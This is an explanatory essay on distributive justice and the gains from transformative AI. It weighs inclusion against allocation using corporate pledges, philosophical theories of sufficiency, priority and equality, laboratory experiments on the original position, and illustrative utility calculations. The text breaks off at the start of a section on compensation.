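# Sharing the gains from advanced AI: does including everyone matter more than how the gains are divided?

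## Who shares in the gains, and how the gains are divided

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as the industrial revolution's. If it arrives, output could grow many times over, but most people might no longer get their share of it through wages. Philosophers, economists and the companies that build AI have argued for about a decade over what should happen to the gains. Some argue that the first task is to make sure everyone gets a worthwhile share, and that the exact proportions matter less. Critics reply that the proportions determine who holds power, who lives longest and whether any guaranteed share lasts.

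The term combines a test of capability with a test of consequences. OpenAI's charter uses a capability test, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, focused on consequences. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers underestimated how large a change this meant. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger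 than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

The argument over sharing depends on both how much work machines do and how much they raise output. If machines do most work, people may no longer be able to rely on wages, while a very large rise in output could make even a small share of the total valuable. One can happen without the other. Machines might replace most workers while raising output only modestly, and then many people would lose their wages with little extra to share among them.

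### Four routes to the gains

A person can gain from transformative AI through wages, income from capital, cheaper or free goods, and public goods such as cures.

Cheaper goods benefit anyone who buys them, whether or not the buyer has a job or owns anything. AI itself is an example. OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent in July 2026, as Sarah Friar reported in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). The price of a million input tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) fell from a dollar to 20 cents. But a price cut does little for someone with no income, and some prices may rise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that he expected many goods to become dramatically cheaper, but that luxury goods and a few limited resources such as land might rise in price even more steeply.

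Most working households now rely on wages for their share of the gains. Economists track this with the labour share, the part of national income paid for work; the rest goes to owners of capital and natural resources. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers get 60 of them. If output grows to 1,000 and the labour share drops to 20 per cent, workers get 200, more than three times what they had, while owners go from 40 to 800. The example assumes that employers still want human workers, which transformative AI makes uncertain.

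Capital income means dividends, interest, rent and increases in the value of what one owns. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that wages have always been more evenly spread than capital income. A shift of income from labour to capital would therefore widen the gap between rich and poor, other things being equal, even if nobody's property changed hands.

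A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for the next. Knowledge of how to cure a disease is one example, although a factory must still make the drug and a patent can keep its price high.

People may not benefit through all these routes at the same time. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economic effects, predicts that owners of AI capital, holders of intellectual property, highly skilled workers and large technology firms will gain most at first, and that many of the gains will spread as more of society adopts the technology. That spread relies on people acquiring skills that complement AI, so it is more plausible if human skills remain scarce than if AI can do most valuable work unaided.

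### Access and allocation

*Built for broad benefit*, a plan for OpenAI by Altman and Pachocki (2026), begins with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They concede that many of electricity's benefits reached people unevenly. The town helps show that "sharing" covers several separate questions: which houses get a line, who owns the power company, and what each household pays.

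Which houses get a power line is a question of access. Ownership and prices are questions of allocation, meaning what share of the gains each person gets, and by what rule. Access and allocation can vary separately. A town can connect every house while high prices send most of the benefit to a single owner. It can also own the company in common and charge every customer the same low rate, but leave outlying farms without electricity.

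Access to AI systems means being able to use the models and computing power oneself, while access to the gains means having a secure and worthwhile part of what AI makes possible, whether through using the systems or by another route. Electricity shows the same difference. A family without a power line to its house still gains if the clinic can now keep its vaccines cold and the electric mill sells cheaper flour, but a family with a line gains little if it cannot afford a lamp. Similarly, a free chatbot account that the provider can cancel next month gives someone access to a system, but may or may not give them a secure part of the gains.

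Whether a share is "worthwhile" depends partly on its size. Nobody would count a yearly payment of one cent as inclusion, so a defender of inclusion must have some minimum amount in mind, even if not a proportion of the gains.

The usual measure of allocation is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. It does not measure inclusion. Suppose a hundred people have 1,000 units of income between them. If one person gets 505 and the other ninety-nine get 5 each, the Gini coefficient is just under 0.5. If sixty people get about 17 each and forty get nothing, it is 0.4, so the second society counts as more equal even though forty people have no income. Someone who puts inclusion first will choose the first society. A critic will ask what stops its richest member, who has more than half of the income, from taking back the others'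 shares.

### Three versions of the claim

The priority of inclusion is the claim that securing everyone's access to the gains should come before deciding how to divide them. People defend moral, political and practical versions of this claim, and any of these can be true while the others are false.

The moral version of the claim is that being left out is worse than getting a smaller share. It appeals partly because of diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of income adds less well-being than the last. A thousand dollars matters far more to someone who has nothing than to a billionaire. Bostrom and colleagues state the claim most sharply when they imagine an extremely rich state deciding how much to give to the rest of the world. They write that in a really extreme case, it might matter little whether the state gives 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and the key thing is that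 it does not give 0 per cent. But they add that more "would be nice", and they separately want to keep wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated.

Their other argument for including everyone is that building superintelligent machines might put all of humanity at risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Since she bears part of the risk, fairness requires that she get part of the benefit if things go well, however rich or poor the world becomes. Under this argument, her portion should also be "commensurate". If that means compensation has to match the risk, a token payment would not be enough, and the argument for inclusion is partly an argument about how the gains are divided. Theories of justice differ on how far the moral version holds.

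The political version of the claim is that governments and companies should settle inclusion first and argue about shares afterwards. The psychologist Joshua Greene gave a reason for acting early in an interview with Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*. Greene said that some person, company or nation will get advanced AI first, and that the time to declare that it is not a private good is before anyone knows who that will be. A person can accept the moral version of the claim and still reject this ordering. If whoever owns the machines could later cancel a guaranteed income, settling ownership first might be the way to protect inclusion. Conversely, a strict egalitarian, who thinks unequal shares are as great a wrong as exclusion, might still want inclusion settled first because poor people cannot wait for the longer negotiation over shares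 to end.

The practical version is a prediction that people who will never agree on shares can agree that nobody should be left out. This could be true even if inclusion had no special moral weight, for instance because the powerful would lose too little by including everyone to bother resisting. The prediction could also fail, however much inclusion mattered morally, if rich countries cared about their own citizens' shares and very little about foreigners' access.

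### Promises without proportions

Some evidence for the practical version comes from statements that AI researchers and companies have already endorsed. Much of the vocabulary goes back to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements from a conference on beneficial AI. Under the principle of Shared Benefit, AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Shared Prosperity, the wealth that AI creates should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity. Under the last principle, superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The list has 5,720 signatures. In 2023 the State of California endorsed all 23 principles as guiding values in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*.

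None of the principles contains a rule for dividing the gains, and their wording on inclusion is also loose. A policy can benefit as many people as possible and still omit those who are hardest to reach, which "all of humanity" would not allow. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the Shared Benefit principle needed a further clause stating that it applies regardless of wealth. Havens thought that without this clause, the principle implied that people would benefit only as far as they could pay. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that the principle rests on consequentialism, the view that only results count, which can justify severe harm to a few people if the total benefit is higher. So the signatories may have agreed on less than their number suggests. Signing required nothing of them, and they could differ over who was included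 as well as how much anyone would get.

OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its charter, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits". The company undertakes to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The charter does not specify how much concentration would be undue. For some years, OpenAI's tax filings also mentioned how the benefits should be divided. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the wording of each filing. Through 2023, OpenAI said it wanted the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In the filing for 2024, this became a mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which roughly keeps the idea of "widely" but drops "evenly". A mission statement on a tax form is weak evidence of what a company intends, and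 Gioino's own concern was the loss of the word "safely". Still, the change fits the view that including everyone matters more than how the gains are divided.

Altman's *Three Observations* goes into more detail about how to share the gains. Altman wrote that technology by itself does not seem to increase equality, and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", which might call for early intervention. The essay names two possible remedies: a "compute budget" that would enable everyone on Earth to use a lot of AI, or driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible. Altman presents these as alternative ways to achieve the same effect, but they include people on different terms. A budget, which has its own difficulties, gives each person an amount of computing power, whereas a low price gives each person as much as they can buy. Havens's complaint about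 the Asilomar wording therefore applies directly to the low price.

In its 2026 statements, OpenAI still emphasized access and added a concern about power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wanted a future in which everyone can have an excellent life, and said governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can help create value. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki set the goal of giving every person on Earth a personal AGI. They wrote that "access matters" and that everyone should have an opportunity for a "meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates. They did not guarantee everyone a share or specify how large a "meaningful" one would be.

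They also wrote that AI will have turned out badly if a few institutions end up holding most of what it can do and "most of the upside". This concerns how the gains are divided. It sets a ceiling on what the few may hold, while the rest of the plan is about a floor for the many, which suggests that Altman and Pachocki do not believe a floor is enough. Taken literally, the ceiling is high, since a handful of firms could hold 45 per cent of the gains without exceeding it. The stress on access also has a commercial side. OpenAI sells the use of AI systems, and Friar describes cheap, widely available intelligence as part of both the mission and the economic engine of the business. OpenAI therefore has reason to treat wide use of its product and wide sharing of the gains as the same thing, but the example of the town with the expensive power company shows that they can differ.

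In October 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approve. A further 2 per cent could follow, at the board's discretion, for every 50 per cent that the company's value rises above a set baseline. The recipients are undecided, but the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) gives a valuation close to $1 trillion for earlier in the year, which would make 5 per cent worth a little under $50 billion. If that were divided among everyone alive, which Anthropic has not proposed, each person would get a single payment of about six dollars. Whether the fund gives anyone a worthwhile share therefore depends on how few people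 it pays, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose them.

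## What justice requires: enough, priority or equality

Whether missing out altogether is worse than getting a smaller share depends on what makes one division of the gains better than another, which philosophers disagree about. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, regardless of who gets it. Egalitarians object to the gaps between people. Other philosophers focus mainly on the people who are worst off, or on whether everyone has enough. Some think it does not matter how the gains are divided, as long as people acquired their property fairly.

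An example with invented numbers shows how much these views differ. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and the transition to transformative AI could have three outcomes. The numbers measure how well people's lives go, so one more unit is the same benefit whoever gets it. In outcome A, both groups are at 100. In outcome B, the worse-off group is at 120 and the better-off group is at 10,000. In outcome C, the worse-off group is at 90 and the better-off group is at 1,000,000.

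| View | What decides the matter | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | The gap between the groups | A |
| Difference principle | The level of the worst-off group | B |
| Utilitarianism | The sum of well-being | C |
| Sufficiency view, if enough is 80 | Whether everyone has enough | No preference |
| Sufficiency view, if enough is 110 | Whether everyone has enough | B |
| Priority view, logarithmic weights | The sum, with extra weight for the worse off | C |
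| Priority view, steeper weights | The sum, with much more weight for the worse off | B |

A well-being of a million is hard to imagine, but it makes the dispute between B and C clear. In moving from B to C, the worse-off group loses a quarter of its well-being and the other group becomes a hundred times better off. Someone who puts inclusion first must decide whether 90 is a worthwhile share before choosing between the two.

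### Having enough

The sufficiency view comes closest to putting inclusion first. It holds that justice requires everyone to have enough and, in its strong form, nothing more. Harry Frankfurt's essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) is its best-known defence. Frankfurt thought that people who believe they object to inequality usually object to poverty, since the gap between the comfortable and the very rich rarely troubles them. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a scarce good to survive, but there are only 40 units. If each person gets four, everyone dies, while an unequal division could save eight.

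Frankfurt wrote in 1987 that if everyone had enough, it would be of "no moral consequence" whether some had more. His book *On Inequality* (2015) softened this to "no special or deliberate concern", which leaves more room to worry about what inequality does to people. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* criticises Frankfurt for dismissing concern about rising inequality after two decades of research by economists and epidemiologists. If wide gaps damage health or trust, they can leave some people without enough, so even someone who cares only about everyone having enough has a reason to narrow them.

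In "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007), Paula Casal split the sufficiency view into a positive thesis, that it matters that people live above a certain threshold, and a negative thesis, that certain further requirements, such as equality, do not matter. As Farrelly explained in "How Sufficient is Sufficiency?" (2007), Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

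The negative thesis is especially hard to accept in a society that is growing very rich. Suppose everyone in a country has enough and AI then doubles its output. On the negative thesis, giving all the new output to the richest person would be no less just than sharing it out. If transformative AI arrives, a rich country might receive much of the gain after reaching the threshold, when justice would no longer require any particular division. But people can put inclusion first without accepting the negative thesis. They accept the positive thesis and can still hold that fair shares come second.

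In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), Liam Shields defended a sufficiency view of this more open kind. He argued that there are weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that once they do, the reasons for giving them more are of a different type. For example, a homeless family's claim to a house might rest on need, and its later claim to part of a national windfall might rest on fairness. Timmer (2021) observed that philosophers now usually define a sufficiency view by a pair of theses drawn from three. A person can therefore hold such a view without accepting the negative thesis.

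*Why not More Equality?* distinguishes indifference to inequalities above the threshold from agnosticism about them. Indifferent people think these inequalities raise no question of justice, while agnostics are undecided. The paper argues that agnostics may have practical reasons to deal with insufficiency first and leave the other inequalities aside. This is close to the political version of the priority of inclusion. The argument is good as long as waiting does no harm, but it is much weaker if the people who do best in the meantime become able to block any later settlement.

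### Where the threshold lies

On Frankfurt's account, a person has enough money when it is reasonable to be content with having no more, which is a higher standard than bare survival. This definition does not give a figure, and the comparison of outcomes in the example depends on one. If enough is 80, everyone has it in all three outcomes. If it is 95, outcome C fails and A and B tie. If it is 110, only B passes.

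A very demanding threshold can favor the outcome in which the worse-off group does worst. If enough is 20,000, nobody has enough in A or B, but half the population does in C, so someone who wants as many people as possible to have enough must choose C. Minimizing everyone's total shortfall instead also favors C once the threshold passes 10,030. Critics similarly object that if the aim is to get people over the threshold, a little help for someone just below it can outrank a lot of help for someone far below.

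Another objection concerns the people who are hardest to help. If benefits above the threshold count for nothing while anyone remains below it, a society must spend everything it can spare on ever rarer diseases and accidents, and nobody will have more than enough. A very wealthy society could help many more of these people, but there may always be someone whose illness it cannot cure.

People also disagree about whether the threshold should rise as society grows richer. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the national median, so its threshold rises with the median. Suppose enough means just a tenth of average well-being. The averages in the three outcomes are 100, 5,060 and 500,045, so the thresholds are 10, 506 and about 50,000. Everyone has enough only in outcome A. So even a low threshold can lead to the same choice as strict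 equality if it rises in step with the average. A defender of inclusion who wants such a threshold is therefore also taking a position on how the gains should be divided.

A fixed threshold is also unsatisfactory. By the standards of 1800, a family could have enough without electricity, antibiotics or a secondary education. If AI led to a cheap cure for most cancers, a patient who could not get it would have too little health care, even if the treatment they did get had been the best in the world ten years earlier.

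A more plausible threshold would depend on what people need and allow the cost of meeting those needs to vary. People need about as many calories in a rich society as in a poor one, but what they need to find work, deal with a bank or appear in public without shame depends on how everyone around them lives.

### Enough to stand as an equal

In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a society whose members relate to one another as equals. She concluded that citizens owe each other lifelong effective access to what they need to function as human beings, as participants in the economy and as citizens. People have effective access to something if they can get it with the means they already have, whether or not they choose to.

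Some of these things must be equal, such as the number of votes each person has, but for most of them people only need enough. To stand as an equal in the United States, a person needs to be able to read, but does not need a doctorate or to speak a foreign language. The standard might be higher in a country where public life takes place in several languages. Anderson's threshold can therefore rise as society changes without being a fixed proportion of the average.

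Once everyone has this much, Anderson did not find further income inequality very troubling in itself. How much is acceptable depends on how easily rich people can turn money into higher status or influence over elections. The theory supports putting access first, but allocation still matters because a large enough fortune could undermine the equal standing that access is supposed to secure.

Transformative AI makes one part of the theory hard to apply. Anderson expected most adults who can work to earn their income, provided jobs are available, and thought that taking part in production was itself important to standing as an equal. If machines did most of the jobs, a monthly payment could replace someone's wages but not their role in production.

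G. A. Cohen also wrote about access, but in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) he proposed "equal access to advantage", meaning that nobody should be at a disadvantage that does not reflect their own choices. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a weak or untalented person may have the same opportunities as everyone else and still be unable to use them. For example, someone who cannot read has the opportunity to use a free text chatbot but may have little access to what it offers.

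"Advantage" covers both resources and well-being. Cohen explained why with an imaginary man who cannot move his legs. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first checking how happy he was, so they care about more than well-being. The man can move his arms better than most people, but moving them causes him severe pain afterwards, which only an expensive medicine prevents. Egalitarians would want to pay for the medicine too, although he can already move his arms well, so they must also care about more than resources.

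On Cohen's view, equal payments would not be enough, because the man needs more money than his neighbours to be as well placed as they are. A high universal minimum would not be enough either, because if one person inherits shares in an AI company and another inherits nothing, the difference between them is due to luck, however comfortable the poorer one is. But Cohen held only that people should be as equal as other values allow, so a follower could still prefer outcome B, where everyone is better off, to outcome A.

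Philosophers call views like this luck egalitarianism. Richard Arneson, replying to Anderson in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), described its aim as eliminating, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Anderson objected that this forces officials to make intrusive and insulting judgments about who deserves help. That objection might be weaker if machines did most of the work, because few people would then have low incomes due to laziness, and officials would have less reason to ask about it.

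### Equality and levelling down

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) gave the name "telic egalitarians" to people who think inequality is bad in itself, not only because of its effects. Deontic egalitarians instead think inequality is unjust when it results from wrongdoing, such as when someone hands out goods unfairly.

Telic egalitarians face what Parfit called the levelling down objection. Suppose a natural disaster destroys everything extra that the better-off have and benefits nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster has made things better in at least one way, because it removed the inequality. It would also be better in one way if all sighted people went blind, even though this would not help anyone who was already blind. Many people find this impossible to believe. In the example, a move from B to A would be worse for both groups, yet a telic egalitarian must see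 some good in it.

Most egalitarians care about well-being as well as equality. Parfit used "moderates" for those who think that inequality never makes an outcome worse overall when it harms nobody. Moderates would choose B over A. Parfit (2012) later argued that they still face a problem, because we should reject a theory that gives implausible reasons for thinking something better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are right.

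Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. Parfit thought Temkin's best example was one in which the worst murderers live happier lives than saints. That seems bad even if it is not bad for any of them, so perhaps inequality can be bad without being bad for anyone. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

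Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection, but they may struggle to include everyone. As Parfit noted, some of them think that when people produce goods together, everyone who contributes should get an equal share. On that view, people who cannot contribute have no claim, and neither do outsiders. If machines did most of the work, these egalitarians could demand equal shares for the people who built and ran them and nothing for anyone else, even if that left most people out.

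Parfit tested the scope of each view by imagining a world divided into two halves that do not know about each other. Half the people could be at 100 and half at 200, or everyone could be at 140. A telic egalitarian can prefer the equal world, although its average is lower. A deontic egalitarian does not object to the unequal one, because nobody did anything wrong.

### Priority for the worse off

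A person might also prefer the equal world out of concern for the people at 100. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but inequality is not bad in itself. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Helping someone at 100 matters just as much whether or not anyone else is at 200. On this view, levelling down does no good, and the divide between insiders and outsiders makes no difference.

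The priority view concerns how much a gain in well-being should count, however much income it took to produce. It is easily confused with diminishing marginal utility, which concerns how much well-being extra income produces. Parfit wrote that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance", so there are two separate reasons to give money to a poor person instead of a rich one. The money adds more to the poor person's well-being, and even a gain of the same size would matter more for someone worse off.

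How much extra weight to give the worse off is a matter of judgement, and the choice between B and C depends on it. With logarithmic weights, the moral value of a life at level *x* is ln *x*, and each further unit counts for 1/*x*. A unit for someone at 100 counts a hundred times as much as a unit for someone at 10,000. The totals are about 9.2 for outcome A, 14.0 for B and 18.3 for C, so C is well ahead despite the extra weight for the worse off.

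Steeper weights reverse the result. If the value of a life is −1/*x*, each further unit counts for 1/*x*², so a unit at 100 counts ten thousand times as much as one at 10,000. The totals are −0.0200 for A, −0.0084 for B and −0.0111 for C, so B is best. No gain at the top could make up for the loss at the bottom, because lowering the worse-off group from 120 to 90 reduces the total by about 0.0028, while raising the better-off group from 10,000 to any level adds less than 0.0001. With logarithmic weights, a large enough gain for the rich can outweigh any loss to the poor that leaves them with something.

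The priority view supports inclusion in most realistic cases, since people who get nothing are usually the worst off. But it has no threshold at which they count as included, and it does not always put their claims first. Depending on how much extra weight it gives to the poor, it may allow a society to make them poorer for the sake of a very large gain to the rich.

### As much as possible for the worst off

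The difference principle rules out that trade. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) held that better prospects for some people are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. The principle applies to a society's basic institutions, within the limits set by equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity. Parfit read it as an extreme version of the priority view that gives absolute priority to the worst-off group.

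In Rawls's example, inequality between entrepreneurs and unskilled workers is just if the entrepreneurs' higher rewards encourage them to do things that raise the workers' prospects, such as speeding up innovation, and if lowering those rewards would leave the workers worse off. Rawls did not try to establish how often these conditions hold, and they might hold less often with transformative AI. If machines did the inventing and managing, high rewards for their owners would encourage less extra effort and would be harder to justify on these grounds.

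Outcome B satisfies the principle if no fourth option gives the worse-off group more than 120. Outcome C violates it, even though the 90 it gives that group might be enough for a good life. Rawls called a scheme unjust when lowering the expectations of the better off would improve the position of the least favoured, and in C this would raise the worse-off group from 90 to 120.

Someone who accepts the difference principle can agree that including everyone is urgent, but cannot treat the division of the gains as a minor question to settle later. The principle would require cutting the better-off group from 10,000 to 5,000 if that raised the worst-off group from 120 to 121. Anderson thought the principle was too demanding, since people in the lower middle might have to make large sacrifices for very small gains at the bottom.

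The principle also sets no limit of its own on the gap between rich and poor. If raising the worst-off group by one unit required raising the other group by a million, the principle would favour doing so. Rawls relied on other principles to prevent such gaps, and assumed that beyond some point the gains of the most favoured would have unjust effects on the political system. Parfit found that Rawls gave three different answers on whether the rich may gain when this neither helps nor harms the poor, and concluded that the most consistent answer is to allow such gains. If so, people who used AI to extend their own lives would do nothing unjust, provided that the treatment could not be shared and its use did not harm the worst off.

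### How people came to own what they have

Robert Nozick would not have chosen between A, B and C. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that justice depends on how people came to own what they have. People are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange or gifts, and society should correct past injustices. As Parfit explained, Nozick thought that asking for the best distribution wrongly assumes that there is something to distribute, when most goods already belong to someone. On this view, if AI companies acquired their wealth fairly, taking some of it to pay for a universal minimum would be unjust, although the owners could choose to give it away.

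Nozick did accept one restriction, which works a little like a minimum. A person may not take an unowned resource if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed in common use. So the owner of the only water hole in a desert cannot charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials and refuses to sell it does not violate the restriction, because others are no worse off than they would be without the invention. AI developers could compare themselves to the researcher. The comparison is less convincing for the land and minerals that data centres use, and it assumes that the developers had a right to the writing and other human work they trained their models on.

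Parfit started from a simpler case, in which goods fall from the sky like manna. Manna does not belong to someone just because it lands in their lap. If so, it is harder to see why people should own whatever they get from having more fertile soil or being born with more talent. Parfit thought this might mean that owners have no principled objection to redistribution. But redistribution would still need a positive reason, which need not favour equal shares. A utilitarian, for example, would give the manna to whoever would benefit most.

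Engineers and investors worked and took risks to produce the gains from AI, but those gains also depend on public research and a long history of other people's ideas. So even people who think desert matters can disagree about how much of the gains the owners deserve. Nozick's theory is the strongest challenge to the moral version of the claim, because it implies that people who have nothing may have no claim of justice to anything.

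### If there were plenty for everyone

David Hume gave a different reason to think that shares might stop mattering. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined that nature supplied everyone with all they could want, without any effort on their part. There would be no point in dividing up goods when everyone already had more than enough, or in calling something mine when I could take another just as good. Hume thought justice would then be useless and nobody would have come up with it. He gave the example of air, which people need more than almost anything else but do not treat as property.

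Rawls adopted much of this in his account of the "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. One is moderate scarcity, which means that resources are scarce enough for people to need to cooperate, but not so scarce that cooperation must break down. People also have different plans and make conflicting claims on the available resources. Without these conditions, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened people with injury or death.

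Even if transformative AI gave everyone plenty of food and medicine, some things would stay scarce, including land in desirable places, high status and political power. Computing power and energy could also remain limited, because people might keep finding new uses for them. People could still make conflicting claims on these goods, so societies would still need rules for allocating them.

Hume also imagined abundance for each person, which a large total does not guarantee. In outcome C, the average is about a hundred times as high as in B, but the worse-off group has less. Medicines can be abundant in warehouses while people who cannot pay for them go without. Hume's argument therefore only partly supports putting inclusion first. It suggests that shares of a good matter less once everyone has plenty of it, but Hume assumed that everyone does.

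Another condition Rawls named is that people have roughly similar powers, so that no one can dominate the rest. Hume thought that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, we should treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. People whose labour nobody needs could end up in the same position as those creatures, dependent on the kindness of whoever controls the machines.

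### What people choose when they do not know their place

Rawls also argued that people would choose the difference principle in the "original position", where they choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, at first with Cheryl Eavey, began testing a version of this idea in the laboratory.

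The experimenters put students into groups of five and taught them four principles for distributing income. A group could maximise the income of the poorest class (the experimenters' version of the difference principle), maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the richest and poorest classes. A group that wanted a floor or a limit had to specify the amount in dollars. The students discussed the options and tried to agree unanimously. The experimenters then used the group's principle to select a distribution, assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly.

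One set of income distributions in the instructions shows why a floor might appeal to people. The distribution with the highest average income, $21,600, left the poorest class with $12,000. With a floor of $14,000, the average could be $21,200. The distribution that was best for the poorest class gave them $15,000, but its average was only $18,200. Raising the poorest class's income from $12,000 to $14,000 therefore lowered the average by $400, while raising it from $14,000 to $15,000 lowered the average by another $3,000.

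*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) brings together results from experiments in Canada, the United States and Poland. Of 81 groups, 63 chose the highest average income above a floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, seven chose to limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, and one chose the difference principle. In some experiments, the students earned their income by doing a task over several rounds, and those who earned most paid towards the floor. Support for the floor largely held once people knew who was paying for it.

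In 1991, Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa compared Polish and American groups and found that the floor was the most popular choice in both countries. Results from other methods are less one-sided. In 2003, Philip Michelbach and colleagues asked individuals to judge income distributions for imaginary societies, and a sizeable minority gave priority to the worst off, in line with the difference principle.

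The experiments are some of the best evidence that people with different views can agree on including everyone, but they are a weak test of what justice requires. The participants were mostly students, and bad luck cost them a few dollars, whereas people in the original position choose for their whole lives. A student who simply wanted to earn as much as possible at little risk would also choose a floor, without thinking about justice. The floor may also have looked like a natural compromise between the highest average and the highest minimum.

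The groups also set their floors at quite different levels. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, choosing the highest average with a floor of 80 leads to C, while raising the floor to 110 leads to B. Two groups could therefore agree on the principle and still choose societies in which the position of the better-off differed by a factor of a hundred.

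## Why a much larger total favours including everyone first

The students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose between average incomes a few thousand dollars apart. If transformative AI raised output a thousandfold, the exact shares would matter less, according to the main argument for including everyone first. Even a small share could pay for nearly everything that makes a life comfortable, while someone with no share would have nothing. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value as people get more of them.

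### A hundredth of an equal share

Suppose someone earns $10,000 a year, and the economy then grows until an equal share of income would be $10 million. This person gets only a hundredth of an equal share, or $100,000. If *c* is income in units of $10,000, the person's *c* rises from 1 to 10, whereas an equal share would have raised it to 1,000.

In this example, a person's income, *c*, rises from 1 to 10, while an equal share would have raised it to 1,000. If well-being is 1 − 1/*c*, doubling income cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and well-being always stays below 1. The person's well-being rises from 0 to 0.9, compared with 0.999 under an equal share, so they get about 90 per cent of the possible gain with a hundredth of the income. If well-being is ln *c*, doubling income halves the value of an extra dollar, and the person gets ln 10 out of a possible ln 1,000, which is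 a third. If well-being rises in a straight line with income, they get 9 units out of 999, or 0.9 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for an economy that grows a millionfold. It also shows what happens to someone who loses their wages to machines and has to live on $1,000 a year.

| Well-being | Part of the possible gain from a hundredth of an equal share, after 1,000-fold growth | The same, after million-fold growth | Harm from falling to $1,000, compared with the benefit of rising to $10 million |
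|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/*c* | 90% | 99.99% | 9 times as large |
| ln *c* | 33% | 67% | A third as large |
| *c* | 0.9% | 1% | Less than a thousandth as large |

With 1 − 1/*c*, the case for inclusion is so strong that a society should accept almost any division of the gains that keeps people from falling to $1,000. With the logarithm, falling to $1,000 does as much harm as rising to $100,000 does good. Inclusion is therefore still urgent, but a person on $100,000 has missed two thirds of what they might have gained. With the straight line, a dollar does the same good whoever receives it, so including the poorest has no special importance.

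Growth also helps the argument less than the percentages suggest. With 1 − 1/*c*, the difference in well-being between an equal share and a hundredth of one shrinks from about 0.1 after thousandfold growth to 0.0001 after millionfold growth. With the logarithm, the difference is always ln 100, or about 4.6, and the person with the smaller share gets a larger percentage of the possible gain only because there is more to gain. With the straight line, the difference grows as fast as the economy. So a larger total makes unequal shares less harmful only if the value of extra income falls faster than it does on the logarithmic curve.

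Economists' estimates of how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises vary, but many lie between the logarithm and 1 − 1/*c*. On a curve midway between the two, where doubling income cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 35 per cent of what it was, the person on $100,000 would get 71 per cent of the possible gain. But nobody has data on a society where an equal share is $10 million, so these estimates may not hold there. The curves also leave out what other people have, and envy or lost status could make a small share worth less than its purchasing power suggests.

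### Compensation and cheap generosity

Bostrom and colleagues made the argument from abundance without choosing between theories of justice. They looked for ways superintelligence should change people's policies whatever their starting point, so that a socialist and a libertarian might both have reason to move in the same direction. Their section on allocation includes two requirements that bear on inclusion.

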